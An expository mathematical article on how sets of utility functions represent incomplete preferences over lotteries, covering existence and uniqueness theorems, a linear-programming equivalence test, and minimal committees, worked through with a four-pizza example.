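# Non-uniqueness of the utility set that represents an incomplete preference

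## Incomplete preferences and the committees that represent them

An incomplete preference is a ranking of options that may leave some pairs unranked. Decision theorists use it to describe a person, household or institution that has no settled view between two options. They represent the ranking with a set of utility functions, where the standard theory uses only one. One option ranks at least as high as another exactly when every function in the set gives it at least as high a value. Many different sets can represent the same ranking. Exactly how far those sets can differ is known, and this bears on the popular idea that an agent with incomplete preferences consists of several smaller agents who must agree before it acts.

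The notation p ≿ q means that p is at least as good as q. An incomplete preference is a preorder, meaning that it is reflexive (every option is at least as good as itself) and transitive (if p ≿ q and q ≿ r, then p ≿ r). If p ≿ q but not q ≿ p, the agent strictly prefers p, written p ≻ q. If both hold, the agent is indifferent between p and q. If neither holds, p and q are incomparable. A preference is complete when it has no incomparable pairs.

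### Telling incomparability from indifference

A customer who is indifferent between two pizzas and a customer who cannot compare them may give the same answer when asked which they would rather have, but a small change in price can distinguish the two cases. Suppose a pepperoni pizza and a mushroom pizza both cost ten dollars, and the customer prefers neither. The shop then takes one cent off the pepperoni pizza, and the customer prefers it to the same pizza at the original price. If the customer was indifferent between the two original pizzas, transitivity implies that they prefer the cheaper pepperoni pizza to the mushroom pizza. If they still have no preference after the price cut, they were not indifferent, and the two original pizzas are incomparable for them.

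Philosophers call this the small improvement argument. Flanigan and Halstead (2018) state it for St Paul's Cathedral and the Eiffel Tower. Neither seems more impressive than the other, yet a tiny improvement to St Paul's does not seem to put it ahead, so the two cannot be equally impressive. Some philosophers reply that the vagueness of a phrase like "more impressive" could produce the same pattern of answers without true incomparability. This reply affects what the gaps in a ranking mean, but it matters less for the mathematics below, which uses only the list of pairs that the agent ranks.

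A single utility function cannot always represent an incomplete preference, even if incomparable options get the same number. *Why Not Subagents?*, an online essay about agents with incomplete preferences, gives a counterexample. Two friends must choose one pizza together, and they switch toppings only if both prefer the switch. One friend's utilities are 2 for mushroom, 3 for pepperoni and 1 for anchovy, and the other's are 1, 2 and 3. Together they have no preference between mushroom and anchovy, or between anchovy and pepperoni. If mushroom and anchovy got the same number, and anchovy and pepperoni did too, then mushroom and pepperoni would be equal, but both friends prefer pepperoni to mushroom.

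### Four pizzas and two utility functions

The running example adapts one from John Wentworth's essay *Why Subagents?* (2019), to which *Why Not Subagents?* is the sequel. An agent chooses among four pizzas: plain, pepperoni, mushroom, and one with both toppings. Two utility functions describe its preference. The function u₁ gives 1 to pizzas with pepperoni and 0 to the others, and u₂ does the same for mushroom.

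| Pizza | u₁ | u₂ | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| plain | 0 | 0 | (0, 0) |
| pepperoni | 1 | 0 | (1, 0) |
| mushroom | 0 | 1 | (0, 1) |
| both | 1 | 1 | (1, 1) |

A set of utility functions that represents a preference in this way is called a committee, and the functions are its members. The unanimity rule links the two: p ≿ q exactly when every member assigns p at least as high a value as q. "Committee" is a figure of speech at this stage, since the members are lists of numbers and the definition does not require anything inside the agent to vote.

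The committee {u₁, u₂} ranks five of the six pairs that the four pizzas form. The pizza with both toppings beats the other three, and pepperoni and mushroom each beat plain. Pepperoni beats plain even though u₂ gives both of them 0, because unanimity requires only that no member's value falls. The sixth pair, pepperoni and mushroom, is incomparable because switching from pepperoni to mushroom lowers u₁ and switching back lowers u₂. Wentworth adds the rule that in such cases the agent keeps whichever pizza it already has. This rule is not part of the preference, and a different agent with the same preference could toss a coin.

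So far the numbers do no more than order the pizzas. They do more work once the agent also ranks lotteries, that is, probability distributions over outcomes. The expected utility of a lottery p under a function u is the average of u weighted by the probabilities:

E(u, p) = the sum, over all outcomes z, of p(z) · u(z).

The unanimity rule for lotteries is then

p ≿ q if and only if E(u, p) ≥ E(u, q) for every member u.

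In the example, E(u₁, p) is the probability that the pizza has pepperoni, and E(u₂, p) is the probability that it has mushroom. These two probabilities place every lottery over the four pizzas at a point in a square. One lottery is at least as good as another exactly when neither probability is lower, so a better lottery is further up, further right, or both.

Lotteries also bring true indifference into the example. An even chance of pepperoni or mushroom gives the point (0.5, 0.5), and so does an even chance of plain or both toppings. The agent is indifferent between these two lotteries, and any improvement to one of them, however small, breaks the tie. If the chance of both toppings in the second lottery rises from 50 to 51 per cent, at the expense of plain, its point moves to (0.51, 0.51) and the agent prefers it. A small improvement does not make pepperoni and mushroom comparable. If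 a lottery with a 99 per cent chance of pepperoni and a 1 per cent chance of both toppings replaces the pepperoni pizza, its point is (1, 0.01), which is still incomparable to mushroom at (0, 1). The same is true even if the chance of both toppings is 99 per cent, which gives the point (1, 0.99).

### The existence theorem

Finding a committee that represents a given preference is harder than deriving a preference from a given committee. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021) recall in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* that von Neumann and Morgenstern, who founded expected utility theory in the 1940s, already doubted that completeness was a realistic assumption. Aumann (1962) gave the first systematic treatment without it in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, and Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004) then proved the exact result in *Expected utility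 theory without the completeness axiom*.

Their theorem concerns lotteries over a compact metric space X. This is a set of outcomes with a distance between them, in which every infinite sequence of outcomes has a subsequence that closes in on some outcome in the set. Sums of money from 0 to 100 dollars form such a space, and so does any finite set, such as the four pizzas. The theorem has four axioms:

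- Reflexivity: p ≿ p, so every lottery is at least as good as itself.
- Transitivity: if p ≿ q and q ≿ r, then p ≿ r, so rankings chain together.
- Independence: p ≿ q if and only if αp + (1 − α)r ≿ αq + (1 − α)r, for every lottery r and every α strictly between 0 and 1, so mixing the same third lottery into both sides in the same proportion never changes a ranking.
- Continuity: if pₙ ≿ qₙ for every n, and the lotteries pₙ and qₙ converge to p and q, then p ≿ q, so a ranking that holds all the way along a sequence also holds at its limit.

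In words, a preference over these lotteries satisfies the four axioms exactly when some committee of continuous utility functions represents it by the unanimity rule. In symbols, with Δ(X) for the set of all lotteries over X:

The relation ≿ satisfies the four axioms if and only if there is a non-empty set U of continuous real-valued functions on X such that, for all p and q in Δ(X), p ≿ q ⇔ E(u, p) ≥ E(u, q) for every u in U.

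Convergence here means that the expected value of every continuous function converges. For the pizzas, this means that the four probabilities converge. Hara, Ok and Riella (2015), in *Coalitional Expected Multi-Utility Theory*, call continuity a regularity condition that no experiment could test, since a violation shows up only in the limit. But continuity does exclude some agents. An agent who always prefers the lottery with the higher chance of pepperoni, and looks at mushroom only to break ties, violates it. This agent prefers a one-in-a-thousand chance of pepperoni, with plain otherwise, to a mushroom pizza for sure, and the same holds for any smaller positive chance. As the chance of pepperoni goes to zero, the lottery converges to a plain pizza, but the agent prefers mushroom to plain. This preference satisfies the other three axioms, yet no committee represents it.

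How much continuity the theorem needs depends on the number of outcomes. If there are finitely many, as with the four pizzas, it is enough to check limits along straight-line mixtures of lotteries. McCarthy and colleagues prove that this weaker condition is not enough when there are infinitely many outcomes, and they leave open whether a condition of intermediate strength would be. *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* (Leonetti, 2022) settles a related question from Dubra and colleagues about lotteries with only finitely many possible results. A suitable form of continuity guarantees a committee for every such preference when the set of outcomes is finite or countable, but not when it is uncountable.

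The proof is easiest to see in the finite case. Moving from lottery q to lottery p shifts probability between pizzas, and four numbers that sum to zero describe the shift. By independence, the ranking depends only on the shift, so a shift that is acceptable from one starting point is acceptable from every starting point where it is possible, as is the same shift at half or twice the size. By transitivity, two acceptable shifts add up to an acceptable shift. By continuity, the set of acceptable shifts includes its boundary. A set with these properties is the overlap of half-spaces, each lying on one side of a flat surface through the point of no change. Each half-space consists of the shifts that do not lower the expected value of some utility function, which assigns one number to each pizza. These functions make up the committee.

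In the running example, the acceptable shifts are those that lower neither the chance of pepperoni nor the chance of mushroom. This set is the intersection of two half-spaces, which correspond to u₁ and u₂.

### What a single utility function leaves open

If a preference satisfies completeness as well as the four axioms, a committee of one utility function can represent it. This is the classical theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern. The function is unique up to multiplying it by a positive constant and adding any constant, neither of which changes the preference it represents.

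Suppose an agent with a complete preference has the utilities 0 for plain, 0.3 for mushroom, 0.6 for pepperoni and 1 for both. It is then indifferent between a pepperoni pizza and a lottery that gives both toppings with probability 0.6 and plain with probability 0.4. Let v be any other function that represents the same preference. Under v, too, the pepperoni pizza and the lottery must come out equal, so

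v(pepperoni) = 0.6 · v(both) + 0.4 · v(plain).

By the same reasoning, v(mushroom) is 30 per cent of the way from v(plain) to v(both). So v = a·u + c, where c is v(plain) and a is v(both) − v(plain), which is positive because the agent prefers both toppings to none. For example, v could take the values 10, 16, 22 and 30, with a = 20 and c = 10. The argument works for any set of outcomes with a best and a worst that are not equally good, because the agent is indifferent between each other outcome and some lottery over those two. The probability of the best outcome in that lottery determines the other outcome's position on the scale.

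A positive affine rescaling multiplies a utility function by a positive number and adds a constant. In the complete case, two functions represent the same preference exactly when each is a positive affine rescaling of the other. We can therefore treat the features that every rescaling preserves as facts about the agent. These include pepperoni's position 60 per cent of the way from plain to both, but not its value of 0.6, which a rescaling can change.

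When a committee has several members, rescaling each one separately leaves the preference unchanged, because it affects no comparison within a member. Other changes also leave the preference unchanged. For example, the pizza committee could gain a third member, u₁ + u₂, which counts toppings and takes the values 0, 1, 1 and 2. If neither u₁ nor u₂ falls, their sum cannot fall, so the new member never blocks a move that the first two allow. The committees {u₁, u₂} and {u₁, u₂, u₁ + u₂} therefore rank every pair of lotteries alike, although u₁ + u₂ is not a rescaled copy of u₁ or u₂. In the geometry of the proof, the third half-space contains the whole set of acceptable shifts, so it removes nothing from that set. Leonetti describes the committee as "essentially unique", and the meaning of that claim depends on which preference-preserving changes "essentially" allows.

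For some uses of a committee, it hardly matters which of the committees representing a preference one chooses. Leonetti mentions a buyer who compares cars by price, fuel efficiency, safety and style. If the members are criteria like these, adding one that sums up two of them is redundant but harmless. He also mentions a decision maker who is unsure of their own future tastes, and public policy, where the members may be the utility functions of actual people, whom one could count. Hara and colleagues suggest thinking of the individual as several "rational selves", and Wentworth goes further and applies the picture to human minds. On that reading the members are parts of the agent, and the two pizza committees give different accounts of it. Both include two parts that each care about a single topping, but one committee adds a third part that would trade one topping for the other. Choices between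 lotteries that follow from the preference could not reveal whether this third part exists.

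## Checking whether two committees represent the same preference

Adding u₁ + u₂ to the pizza committee is one of many changes that don't affect the preference it represents. Dubra and colleagues characterise all such changes in their uniqueness theorem. They prove that two committees represent the same preference exactly when they have the same cone.

The cone of a committee U, written ⟨U⟩, contains every function of the form

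a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + aₖwₖ + c,

where w₁, …, wₖ are members of U, each weight a₁, …, aₖ is zero or positive, and c is any constant. It also contains the limits of such functions. In symbols, the theorem is:

U and V represent the same preference if and only if ⟨U⟩ = ⟨V⟩.

Each part of the formula permits one kind of change to a committee:

- Rescaling a member: we can multiply u₁ by 5, for example.
- Adding a constant: it can be positive or negative.
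- Adding a weighted sum of members: u₁ + u₂ is one example. The weights cannot be negative, because a function such as u₁ − u₂ falls when the chance of mushroom rises.
- Taking limits: if every function in a sequence gives p at least as high an expected utility as q, so does the function to which the sequence converges.

For single-member committees {u} and {v}, the theorem reduces to the classical result that v is a positive affine rescaling of u if the two committees have the same cone and neither function is constant. Dubra and colleagues credit earlier writers with versions of the theorem, including versions from work on stochastic orders, which rank probability distributions by the expected values of a given set of functions.

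### Proof for finitely many outcomes

Suppose there are n outcomes. A utility function is then a list of n numbers, and a lottery is a list of n probabilities. For two lotteries p and q, let d = p − q, whose entries sum to zero. Let u · d be the sum, over all outcomes, of the outcome's utility under u times its entry in d. This equals E(u, p) − E(u, q), so p ≿ q under the committee U exactly when u · d ≥ 0 for every member u.

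One direction of the theorem is arithmetic. Let v = a₁w₁ + … + aₖwₖ + c be a function in the cone of U. Then

v · d = a₁(w₁ · d) + … + aₖ(wₖ · d).

The constant drops out because it contributes c times the sum of the entries of d, which is zero. If every member of U gives p at least as high an expected utility as q, each term on the right is nonnegative, so v · d is too. This also holds for limits, since nonnegative numbers cannot converge to a negative number. A committee therefore represents the same preference as its cone, so if ⟨U⟩ = ⟨V⟩, then U and V represent the same preference.

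For the other direction, suppose that a function v lies outside ⟨U⟩. We need two lotteries p and q such that every member of U gives p at least as high an expected utility as q, while v gives it a lower one. Treat functions as points in n-dimensional space. There ⟨U⟩ is a closed convex cone, which means that it contains its limits, and that sums and non-negative multiples of its points stay inside it. Let w be the point of ⟨U⟩ nearest to v, and let d = w − v. Then:

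- u · d ≥ 0 for every u in ⟨U⟩. Otherwise a small step from w in the direction of u would stay in the cone and come closer to v.
- w · d = 0. Otherwise stretching or shrinking w slightly would bring it closer to v.
- v · d < 0, because v = w − d, and so v · d = w · d − d · d = −d · d.

The list d, which separates v from the cone ⟨U⟩, can be turned into a pair of lotteries. The constant functions 1 and −1 both lie in ⟨U⟩, so the sum of the entries of d is both at least and at most zero, so it is zero. If the positive entries add up to m, the negative entries add up to −m. Dividing the positive entries by m gives a lottery p, and dividing the negative entries by −m gives a lottery q, so d = m(p − q). Leonetti proves that this is the only way to write d as a positive multiple of the difference between two lotteries with no possible outcome in common.

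Since d = m(p − q), every member of U gives p at least as high an expected utility as q, while v gives p a lower expected utility than q. U therefore ranks p at least as high as q, but no committee containing v does. So if U and V are equivalent, every member of V must lie in ⟨U⟩, and therefore so must all of ⟨V⟩. The same argument with U and V swapped shows that ⟨U⟩ is contained in ⟨V⟩, so the two cones are equal.

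### A test by linear programming

For finite committees over finitely many outcomes, the proof yields a procedure that a computer can carry out using linear programs, which are problems of finding numbers that satisfy given linear equations and inequalities, often while maximizing or minimizing a linear quantity. The procedure does not need to take limits, because the weighted sums of finitely many functions already form a closed set. This follows from the Minkowski–Weyl theorem. *Coordinate-Free Utility Theory* (Aryal, 2025) relies on the same theorem for preferences over a finite set of alternatives, and also notes that the finite case can be handled with linear programming.

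To compare U = {u₁, …, uₘ} with V:

1. Take a member v of V. Look for weights a₁, …, aₘ, all zero or positive, and a constant c of either sign, such that a₁u₁(z) + … + aₘuₘ(z) + c = v(z) for every outcome z.
2. If there is no solution, the committees are not equivalent. To find lotteries that tell them apart, choose p and q to make E(v, p) − E(v, q) as small as possible, subject to E(u, p) ≥ E(u, q) for every u in U.
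3. If there is a solution, go on to the next member of V.
4. When every member of V has passed, exchange the two committees and repeat.

The smallest value in step 2 is never above zero, because p and q can be the same lottery. It is zero if v lies in the cone of U and negative if it does not. Many solvers also output a separating list d when a program like the one in step 1 has no solution, and dividing by m as in the proof turns d into two lotteries.

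Stopping before step 4 is a common error. If every member of V passes, then V ranks p at least as high as q whenever U does. But V may also rank pairs that U leaves incomparable. Only the reverse test can rule this out.

### Two comparisons of pizza committees

The following table gives the values of the functions in both comparisons.

| Pizza | u₁ | u₂ | 3u₁ + u₂ + 7 | 2u₁ + u₂ | u₁ + 2u₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
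| plain | 0 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| pepperoni | 1 | 0 | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| mushroom | 0 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 2 |
| both | 1 | 1 | 11 | 3 | 3 |

Suppose we add 3u₁ + u₂ + 7 to {u₁, u₂}. The four pizzas give four equations:

c = 7, a₁ + c = 10, a₂ + c = 8 and a₁ + a₂ + c = 11.

The first three equations give c = 7, a₁ = 3 and a₂ = 1, which also satisfy the fourth. The other direction needs no calculation, because u₁ and u₂ are both members of the larger committee. The two committees are therefore equivalent.

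Leaving out the constant c gives the wrong answer here. Every weighted sum of u₁ and u₂ is 0 for the plain pizza, but the new member is 7, so the program has no solution without c. Software that restricts all unknowns to non-negative values by default causes a similar mistake with a function such as u₁ − 7, where c must be −7. One remedy is to first subtract from every function its value for the plain pizza, so that no constant is needed.

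An added member can also fail because no weights, positive or negative, reproduce it. Let h give 1 to every pizza with at least one topping and 0 to the plain one. The first three equations require c = 0, a₁ = 1 and a₂ = 1, but the fourth requires a₁ + a₂ = 1. Under h, an even chance of pepperoni or mushroom has expected utility 1, while an even chance of plain or both toppings has expected utility 0.5, so adding h would end the agent's indifference between these two lotteries.

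For the second comparison, let U = {u₁, u₂} and V = {2u₁ + u₂, u₁ + 2u₂}. The two committees rank the four pizzas the same way, with pepperoni and mushroom as the only incomparable pair. Both members of V are weighted sums of u₁ and u₂ with positive weights, so V passes the check against U.

The test fails in the other direction. All the functions give 0 to plain, so the constant must be zero. Writing u₁ as a(2u₁ + u₂) + b(u₁ + 2u₂) then requires 2a + b = 1 and a + 2b = 0. The only solution is a = 2/3 and b = −1/3, but the weights can't be negative. So u₁ lies outside the cone of V, and the committees represent different preferences.

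The difference appears in a choice between a pepperoni pizza for sure and a gamble that gives a pizza with both toppings with probability 0.9 and a plain pizza with probability 0.1.

| Function | Gamble | Pepperoni for sure |
|---|---|---|
| 2u₁ + u₂ | 2.7 | 2 |
| u₁ + 2u₂ | 2.7 | 1 |
| u₁ | 0.9 | 1 |
| u₂ | 0.9 | 0 |

The committee V prefers the gamble, but under U the two options are incomparable, because u₁ is lower for the gamble and u₂ is higher. Any chance s of both toppings from two thirds up to, but not including, 1 separates the committees as 90 per cent does, because V ranks the gamble at least as high as the pepperoni pizza when 3s ≥ 2, and u₁ is lower for the gamble whenever s < 1.

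Step 2 of the procedure finds the pair of lotteries on which u₁ differs most from V. Lowering the chance of pepperoni by one percentage point is acceptable under V only if the chance of mushroom rises by at least two. The chance of mushroom can rise by at most 100 points, so the chance of pepperoni can fall by at most 50. Moving from an even chance of pepperoni or plain to a mushroom pizza for sure reaches this limit. The expected utilities of the sure mushroom pizza and the even chance are, respectively, 1 and 1 under 2u₁ + u₂, 2 and 0.5 under u₁ + 2u₂, but 0 and 0.5 under u₁.

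Comparing the committees only on sure outcomes would not have revealed this difference. For both members of V, a large enough gain of one topping makes up for some loss of the other, but exchanging a whole pepperoni pizza for a whole mushroom pizza is too coarse a change to show this. For an agent who ranks only sure outcomes, U and V do represent the same preference, and the theory of such agents differs from the one here.

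Rounding can also cause errors. The committee {1000u₁ + u₂, u₁ + 1000u₂} is also not equivalent to U, but the largest fall in u₁ that it accepts is 0.001. A solver that tolerates small errors in its equations may wrongly report that the two are equivalent. Calculating with exact fractions avoids this problem, and the size of the minimum in step 2 shows how close a failed comparison came to passing.

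### Infinite committees

The same family of committees shows why the cone has to include limits. For each whole number n ≥ 2, take the functions n·u₁ + u₂ and u₁ + n·u₂, which are the members of V when n = 2. For any single n, these two functions form a committee that is not equivalent to {u₁, u₂}, by the same calculation as before. But the infinite committee that contains both functions for every n is equivalent to {u₁, u₂}.

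Dividing n·u₁ + u₂ by n gives u₁ + u₂/n, which converges to u₁ as n grows, and u₂ is a limit in the same way. If a move lowers the chance of pepperoni at all, then for a large enough n the expected value of n·u₁ + u₂ falls, whatever happens to the chance of mushroom. The infinite committee therefore accepts only the moves that lower neither chance. Without limits, the infinite committee's cone would not contain u₁, and the test would wrongly classify the committees as different.

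McCarthy and colleagues use this construction to build a committee in which every member rises whenever the agent strictly prefers the change, a property some theorists want. The function u₂ lacks this property because it gives pepperoni and plain the same value, even though pepperoni is strictly better. The sum u₁ + u₂ has it. Adding n times each member of the original committee to this sum, for every n, gives an equivalent committee whose members all have the property. McCarthy and colleagues prove that the method works whenever a preference has a committee and at least one utility function rises with every strict improvement.

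### Infinitely many outcomes

If there are infinitely many outcomes, "limit" can have several meanings, and the test is reliable only with a suitable one. For both directions of the proof to work, a sequence of functions should count as converging to w when their expected utilities converge to E(w, p) for every lottery p that the agent ranks. (The general theory also allows limits of more complicated families than sequences.) If every function in the sequence gives lottery q at least as much expected utility as lottery p, then so does the limit. Conversely, for any function outside the closed cone, the agent's lotteries include some pair p and q such that every function in the committee gives q at least as much expected utility as p, but the outside function gives q less.

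McCarthy and colleagues prove the uniqueness theorem for mixture spaces. A mixture space is a set of options with a rule for mixing any two of them in given proportions, and lotteries are the main example. Each committee member is a function whose value at a mixture is the average of its values at the parts, weighted by their proportions. Two committees represent the same preference exactly when their cones, constants included, have the same closure under convergence at every option. The theorem requires no continuity axiom and no limit on the number of outcomes, because both committees are assumed to exist already.

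Dubra and colleagues prove their version for bounded continuous functions on any metric space. When the space is also compact, as with sums of money from 0 to 100 dollars, they note that uniform convergence, a more familiar kind of limit, gives the same cone. Functions converge uniformly when the largest gap between them and their limit, over all outcomes, shrinks to zero.

Uniform convergence can give the wrong answer elsewhere. Suppose a shop sells pizzas with any number of olives, and the agent ranks lotteries with finitely many possible results. For each n ≥ 1, let tₙ give 1 to a pizza with at least n olives and 0 to any other. The committee {t₁, t₂, t₃, …} ranks p at least as high as q when, for every n, the chance of at least n olives is no lower under p. The expected number of olives is the sum of these chances, so adding a member whose utility is the number of olives changes no ranking.

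The counting function is the infinite sum t₁ + t₂ + t₃ + …. Only the first k terms matter for a pizza with k olives, so the partial sums reach the correct value at every outcome, and the counting function belongs to the cone. But the partial sums never come uniformly close to it. The sum of the first 10 terms gives 10 to a pizza with a million olives, and every other partial sum also falls far short when there are enough olives. A test that used uniform convergence would therefore reject the counting function, even though adding it to the committee doesn't change the preference.

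Whether two committees are equivalent can also depend on which lotteries the agent ranks. Let r be the lottery that gives one olive with probability 1/2, two with probability 1/4, three with probability 1/8, and so on. One committee consists of all bounded functions of the number of olives. The other consists only of those bounded functions whose expected value under r equals their value for a pizza without olives. If the agent ranks only lotteries with finitely many possible results, the committees are equivalent, because each leaves any two different lotteries incomparable. The second committee is indifferent between two different lotteries only if their difference is a multiple of the difference between r and no olives, which is impossible for two such lotteries because r has infinitely many possible results. If the agent also ranks r, the committees are no longer equivalent, because the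 second is indifferent between r and a pizza without olives, while the first finds them incomparable.

These difficulties don't arise for finite committees, even when there are infinitely many outcomes, because their cones are already closed. We only need to find weights and a constant that work at every outcome. A few outcomes usually determine the weights, and we can then check the resulting formula at the others.

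### Countable and uncountable sets of outcomes

Leonetti adds a uniqueness result to his existence theorem for countable sets of outcomes. A set is countable if it is finite or we can list its members as a first, a second, a third and so on. If the set of outcomes is countable, any two committees for the same preference have the same cone. Since each lottery has finitely many possible results, convergence of functions here means convergence at each outcome.

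In Leonetti's continuity axiom, a sequence of lotteries converges only if the expected value of every function converges, however fast the function grows. He also proves a version in which only the expected values of bounded functions must converge. More sequences then count as convergent, so the axiom is stronger, and it guarantees that there is a committee of bounded functions. The uniqueness result still holds, with cones that contain only bounded functions.

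When the set of outcomes is uncountable, a committee need not exist. Leonetti's counterexample divides the outcomes into pairs. In each pair, an upgrade shifts probability from one particular outcome to its partner. The agent accepts an upgrade in one special pair whenever it comes with upgrades in any n other pairs, each 1/n² times the size of the special one. The agent also accepts whatever else the axioms then require. Leonetti shows that no sequence of these acceptable shifts converges to the special upgrade alone, so the axioms allow the agent to refuse it.

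No committee can match this refusal. Suppose a utility function gives the special upgrade a value of −1 but accepts all the combined shifts. Then the small upgrades in any collection of other pairs must be worth at least 1 in total. Because there are uncountably many pairs, some number K is an upper bound on the value of a full-sized upgrade in infinitely many of them. (If every whole number were such a bound for only finitely many pairs, we could list all the pairs.) Choose n of these pairs, with n larger than K. Their small upgrades are worth at most n · K/n² = K/n in total, which is less than 1, a contradiction. Every utility function that accepts the combined shifts therefore also accepts the special upgrade, and so does any committee that accepts them.

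With a countable set of outcomes, such a utility function exists. Number the other pairs 1, 2, 3 and so on, and let a full-sized upgrade in pair i be worth 2i. Any n of these upgrades are together worth at least 2 + 4 + … + 2n = n(n + 1). Dividing by n² gives at least (n + 1)/n, which is more than 1. This function therefore accepts every combined shift but rejects the special upgrade.

The counterexample is compatible with the existence theorem of Dubra and colleagues, which also covers some uncountable sets, because the two use different continuity axioms. Dubra and colleagues define convergence using only continuous functions, so many more sequences of lotteries converge, and their axiom excludes preferences that Leonetti's allows. Leonetti concludes that, on an uncountable compact metric space, no preference that satisfies their axioms agrees with his counterexample on all lotteries with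 finitely many possible results. The counterexample does not affect the uniqueness theorem, which applies to any two committees that exist, whatever the number of outcomes.

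## Finding the largest and the smallest committee

All committees that represent a given preference have the same cone, but they can differ greatly in size. One of them contains all the others. Whether a smallest one also exists depends on how much the agent ranks.

### The largest committee

A utility function u never contradicts a preference if E(u, p) ≥ E(u, q) whenever p ≿ q. Let L be the set of all such functions. If any committee U represents the preference, then L represents it too:

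- If p ≿ q, every function in L gives p at least as high an expected utility as q, by definition.
- If every function in L gives p at least as high an expected utility as q, so does every member of U, because the members of U never contradict the preference and therefore belong to L. Since U represents the preference, p ≿ q.

Every committee for the preference is contained in L, so L is the unique largest committee. McCarthy and colleagues point out that the uniqueness theorem amounts to the claim that the cone of any committee is L. For a given preference, L depends only on which functions we admit. Dubra and colleagues, for example, admit only bounded continuous functions, so their largest committee contains no others.

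For the pizza agent, we can check whether a function w belongs to L without going through every pair of lotteries. Three conditions are enough:

- w(pepperoni) ≥ w(plain)
- w(mushroom) ≥ w(plain)
- w(plain) + w(both) = w(pepperoni) + w(mushroom)

The third holds because the agent is indifferent between an even chance of plain or both toppings and an even chance of pepperoni or mushroom. A function that meets all three equals a·u₁ + b·u₂ + c, where c is the value of plain, and a and b are the amounts by which the values of pepperoni and mushroom exceed c. These are exactly the functions in the cone of {u₁, u₂}.

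Each further pair that an agent ranks adds a condition, which can shrink L but never enlarge it. L contains every function if the agent ranks no two different lotteries, and only one function, its rescaled copies and the constants if the preference is complete. Aryal, who works with rankings of sure outcomes, treats the corresponding cone as the agent's utility and each function in it as a partial view.

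### Removing redundant members

The largest committee is infinite and mostly redundant. To look for a small one, we can start from a finite committee and remove members:

1. Remove any constant functions, which never block a change. (An agent that is indifferent between all lotteries needs one constant function as its only member; leave this case aside.)
2. Take a member and use the linear program from the previous section to test whether it lies in the cone of the others. If it does, remove it.
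3. Repeat with the members that remain until none of them passes the test.

The result is a minimal committee. Removing members one at a time is important. For example, in {u₁, 2u₁, u₂}, u₁ and 2u₁ are each redundant, but removing both would leave an agent that cares only about mushroom.

The procedure can fail for infinite committees, such as the one from the previous section that contains n·u₁ + u₂ and u₁ + n·u₂ for every n ≥ 2. Each member is redundant, since the rest still have u₁ and u₂ as limits. Any subset that represents the preference must contain functions of both kinds with arbitrarily large n, so it still represents the preference after one more function is removed. The committee therefore contains no minimal committee, even though it is equivalent to the minimal committee {u₁, u₂}.

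### When there is only one minimal committee

Removing members in different orders can lead to different minimal committees. To see when this can't happen, we need to identify the members that no other functions can replace. A non-constant function e in the cone is an extreme member if every way of writing it as a weighted sum of functions in the cone, plus a constant, uses a rescaled copy of e. All the rescaled copies of an extreme member form one extreme direction. An opposed pair is two non-constant functions u and −u that both lie in the cone.

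Suppose there are finitely many outcomes, and the cone has finitely many extreme directions and no opposed pair. Then every finite committee contains a rescaled copy of each extreme member, and one member from each extreme direction is enough to represent the preference.

The first half follows from the definition. Let e be an extreme member and U a finite committee. The cone of U contains e. Because U is finite, its cone is closed without adding limits, so e is a weighted sum of members of U plus a constant. One of those members must be a rescaled copy of e.

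For the second half, take a finite committee and remove redundant members until a minimal committee {w₁, …, wₖ} is left. (A standard theorem of convex geometry guarantees that there is a finite committee to start from: a closed cone with no opposed pair consists of the weighted sums of its extreme members, plus constants.) Suppose that w₁ is not extreme. Then it is a weighted sum, plus a constant, of functions in the cone that are not rescaled copies of w₁. Each of these is in turn a weighted sum of w₁, …, wₖ plus a constant. Substituting gives

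w₁ = A₁w₁ + A₂w₂ + … + Aₖwₖ + C,

where no Aᵢ is negative. There are three cases:

- If A₁ < 1, we can move A₁w₁ to the left and divide by 1 − A₁. This makes w₁ a weighted sum of the other members plus a constant, so w₁ is redundant, and the committee was not minimal.
- If A₁ > 1, the same steps make −w₁ a weighted sum of the other members plus a constant. Then w₁ and −w₁ are an opposed pair.
- If A₁ = 1, then A₂w₂ + … + Aₖwₖ is constant. If one of these weights is positive, say A₂, then −w₂ is a weighted sum of other members plus a constant, and w₂ and −w₂ are an opposed pair. If all of them are zero, the functions we started with were multiples of w₁ plus constants. At least one of them was not constant, so it was a rescaled copy of w₁ after all.

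Every case contradicts an assumption, so each member of the minimal committee is extreme. No two members share the same extreme direction, since one of them would be redundant. The minimal committee is therefore unique apart from rescaling its members, and the order in which we remove members does not matter.

The pizza agent meets both conditions. Every function in its cone has the form a·u₁ + b·u₂ + c with a and b non-negative. If such functions add up to u₁, then b must be zero in each of them, so those that are not constant are rescaled copies of u₁. This makes u₁ extreme, and u₂ is extreme by the same argument. Functions with both a and b positive, such as u₁ + u₂, are not extreme. The cone contains no opposed pair, because the negative of a non-constant function in it would have a negative a or b. Every finite committee for this agent therefore includes a member that depends only on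 pepperoni and a member that depends only on mushroom.

### What rules out opposed pairs

A committee's list of members may not show an opposed pair even when the cone contains one, but a linear program can find it. After removing the constant members, the program searches for nonnegative weights, not all zero, that make the weighted sum of the remaining members constant. If such weights exist, the cone contains the negative of every member with a positive weight. Conversely, if the cone contains an opposed pair u and −u, adding the weighted sums that represent them gives such weights.

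We can also read the answer off the preference. With n outcomes, the differences between lotteries span a space of n − 1 dimensions, because their entries sum to zero. There is no opposed pair exactly when the ranked differences, those of the form p − q with p ≿ q, span this whole space:

- Suppose that u and −u both lie in the cone, and that p ≿ q. Then E(u, p) is both at least and at most E(u, q), so the two are equal. If the ranked differences span all directions, u gives the same expected utility to every lottery, which makes it constant.
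- If the ranked differences do not span all directions, linear algebra supplies a non-constant function u whose expected utility is the same for both lotteries in every ranked pair. Neither u nor −u ever contradicts the preference, so both belong to the largest committee.

In the pizza example, the space has three dimensions, and moving from plain to each of the other pizzas gives three independent ranked differences. More generally, there is no opposed pair if a chain of ranked pairs connects each outcome to every other, regardless of the direction of each ranking.

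Such a chain is sufficient but not necessary. Consider three outcomes a, b and c, and write a utility function as a list of its values in that order. The committee {(0, 3, −2), (0, −2, 3)} leaves every pair of sure outcomes incomparable. But the agent prefers an even chance of b or c to a, because both members give the lottery 0.5 and a only 0. The agent also prefers every lottery over b and c in which the chance of b is between 40 and 60 per cent to a. The differences between these lotteries and a span the two-dimensional space, so the minimal committee is unique although the agent ranks no two sure outcomes.

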